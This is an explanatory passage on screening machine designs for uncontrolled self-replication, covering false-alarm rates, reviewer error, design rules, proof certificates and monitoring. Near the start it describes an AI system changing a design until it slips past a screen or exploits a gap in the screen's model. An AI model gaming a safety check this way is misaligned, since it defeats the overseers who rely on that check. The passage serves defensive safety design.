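A 5% false-positive rate on a million designs a year would give about 50,000 false alarms. If each took one working day to investigate, the screening body would need around 230 full-time reviewers.

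An unsound screen might raise fewer alarms, but AI systems can try many variants of a design. If each variant of a replicator has an independent one in 1,000 chance of getting through, the probability that at least one passes in 1,000 attempts is 63%. A sound screen would block every attempt unless its model was wrong.

However, an AI system that changes a design until it passes may also find a version that relies on a process missing from the model. In discussing specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that a measure that usually tracks safety can stop doing so when a capable system optimises for it.

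### Reviewing, refining and restricting designs

Human reviewers can use knowledge that isn't built into the screen. An engineer might notice that a print head could make controllers even though the specification doesn't mention it. But if only about one alarm in 500 is real, reviewers may start to assume that every alarm is false, as engineers have done with imprecise software tools. If a million designs a year included 100 replicators and reviewers wrongly released one in 50 of them, two would get through each year, so the procedure as a whole would be unsound even though the screen was sound.

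Refinement can remove false alarms without this risk, because a more precise analysis still covers every behaviour in the model. If it removed 90% of the false alarms in the example, 50 would remain for each replicator instead of 500. An AI system could suggest a conserved total or a better way to split the cases. A poor suggestion would waste time but couldn't lead to a false clearance if a sound analyser checked it.

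As with the Airbus programs, refinement would work best on designs that resemble each other, such as thousands of machines designed by one AI tool. It can't remove alarms caused by missing measurements.

Design rules prevent some of the alarms from arising. A set of rules for workshops might require that:

- every machine contains one sealed controller
- only an outside supplier can make controllers, and it delivers a fixed number
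- no machine can load new plans

If the workshop follows these rules, the number of machines can never exceed the number of controllers, including those already installed, so the screen wouldn't need to analyse the rest of the production process. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative specifications of this kind, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety.

However, the rules exclude useful designs. A lunar factory that makes all its own parts would break them even if some other feature kept its growth under control. Designers would also have to accept the rules before they started work, because adding a sealed controller to a finished design could be expensive.

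### Certificates supplied with a design

A screening body could instead require designers to supply the proof. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is usually much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker. Nobody would have to trust the tool that found the proof, as with the certificates that SMPT exports for Petri nets.

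For a production network, a simple certificate could be a list of points for the item types. This follows from the conserved totals described earlier, though nobody seems to use it for replication screening. The checker would apply four rules:

1. No item has a negative number of points.
2. Each machine has at least one point.
3. Unlimited food has no points.
4. No process increases the total number of points.

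If the certificate passes, the number of machines can never exceed the starting total of points. For M, the designer could assign one point to each machine and controller and none to bodies, which gives the familiar limit of six machines.

If the print head can also make controllers, the same certificate fails because printing a controller adds a point. Giving controllers no points doesn't help, since assembly would then increase the total. No certificate of this kind can pass, because the number of machines really can grow without limit, so a dishonest designer can't get around the check by choosing different points.

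Even for a large factory, with 50,000 processes that each involve ten types of item, the checker needs about 500,000 multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a second.

Some harmless designs would need a different kind of certificate. Suppose a workshop has a design for M with the controller-printing head but no machine to start with. Nothing can happen, yet no list of points will pass, because rule 4 also covers processes that can never run. The designer could instead point out that the set {M} is an empty siphon, which the checker could also confirm quickly. A practical screen would need to accept several types of certificate, and some harmless designs would still have none.

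With certificates, designers have to deal with most of the false alarms. In the earlier example, the designers of the 500 harmless designs would have to find better proofs or change their designs. They know their own work and can work in parallel. Small companies might struggle with the cost, at least until proof tools become cheaper. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verifying each new system to fall once people have agreed on specifications and developed methods that scale.

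However, designers should not have sole control over the world model, because M's certificate would pass if its designer left controller printing off the process list. The screening body could reduce this risk by keeping its own catalogue of what each tool can do and using it to generate the process list. Ammann argues more generally that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those carefully. Her programme is funding tools to help find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

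A company may also want to keep its design secret. Ammann suggests that cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without revealing the underlying data, might eventually let outsiders check a certificate for a confidential design. She says adapting them needs more research.

Finally, someone has to confirm that the proof applies to the machine as built, which Ammann lists as an open problem. An inspector could compare the machine with its approved design and repeat the inspection after repairs or upgrades, but might still miss a hidden tool or a modified part.

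Monitoring can catch some of the remaining errors. Ammann proposes checking whether observations of a running system are consistent with its mathematical model. In M's workshop, regularly counting the machines and controllers would detect one kind of error. If the total ever exceeded six, the model would be wrong, and the operators could stop the workshop before it built many more machines.
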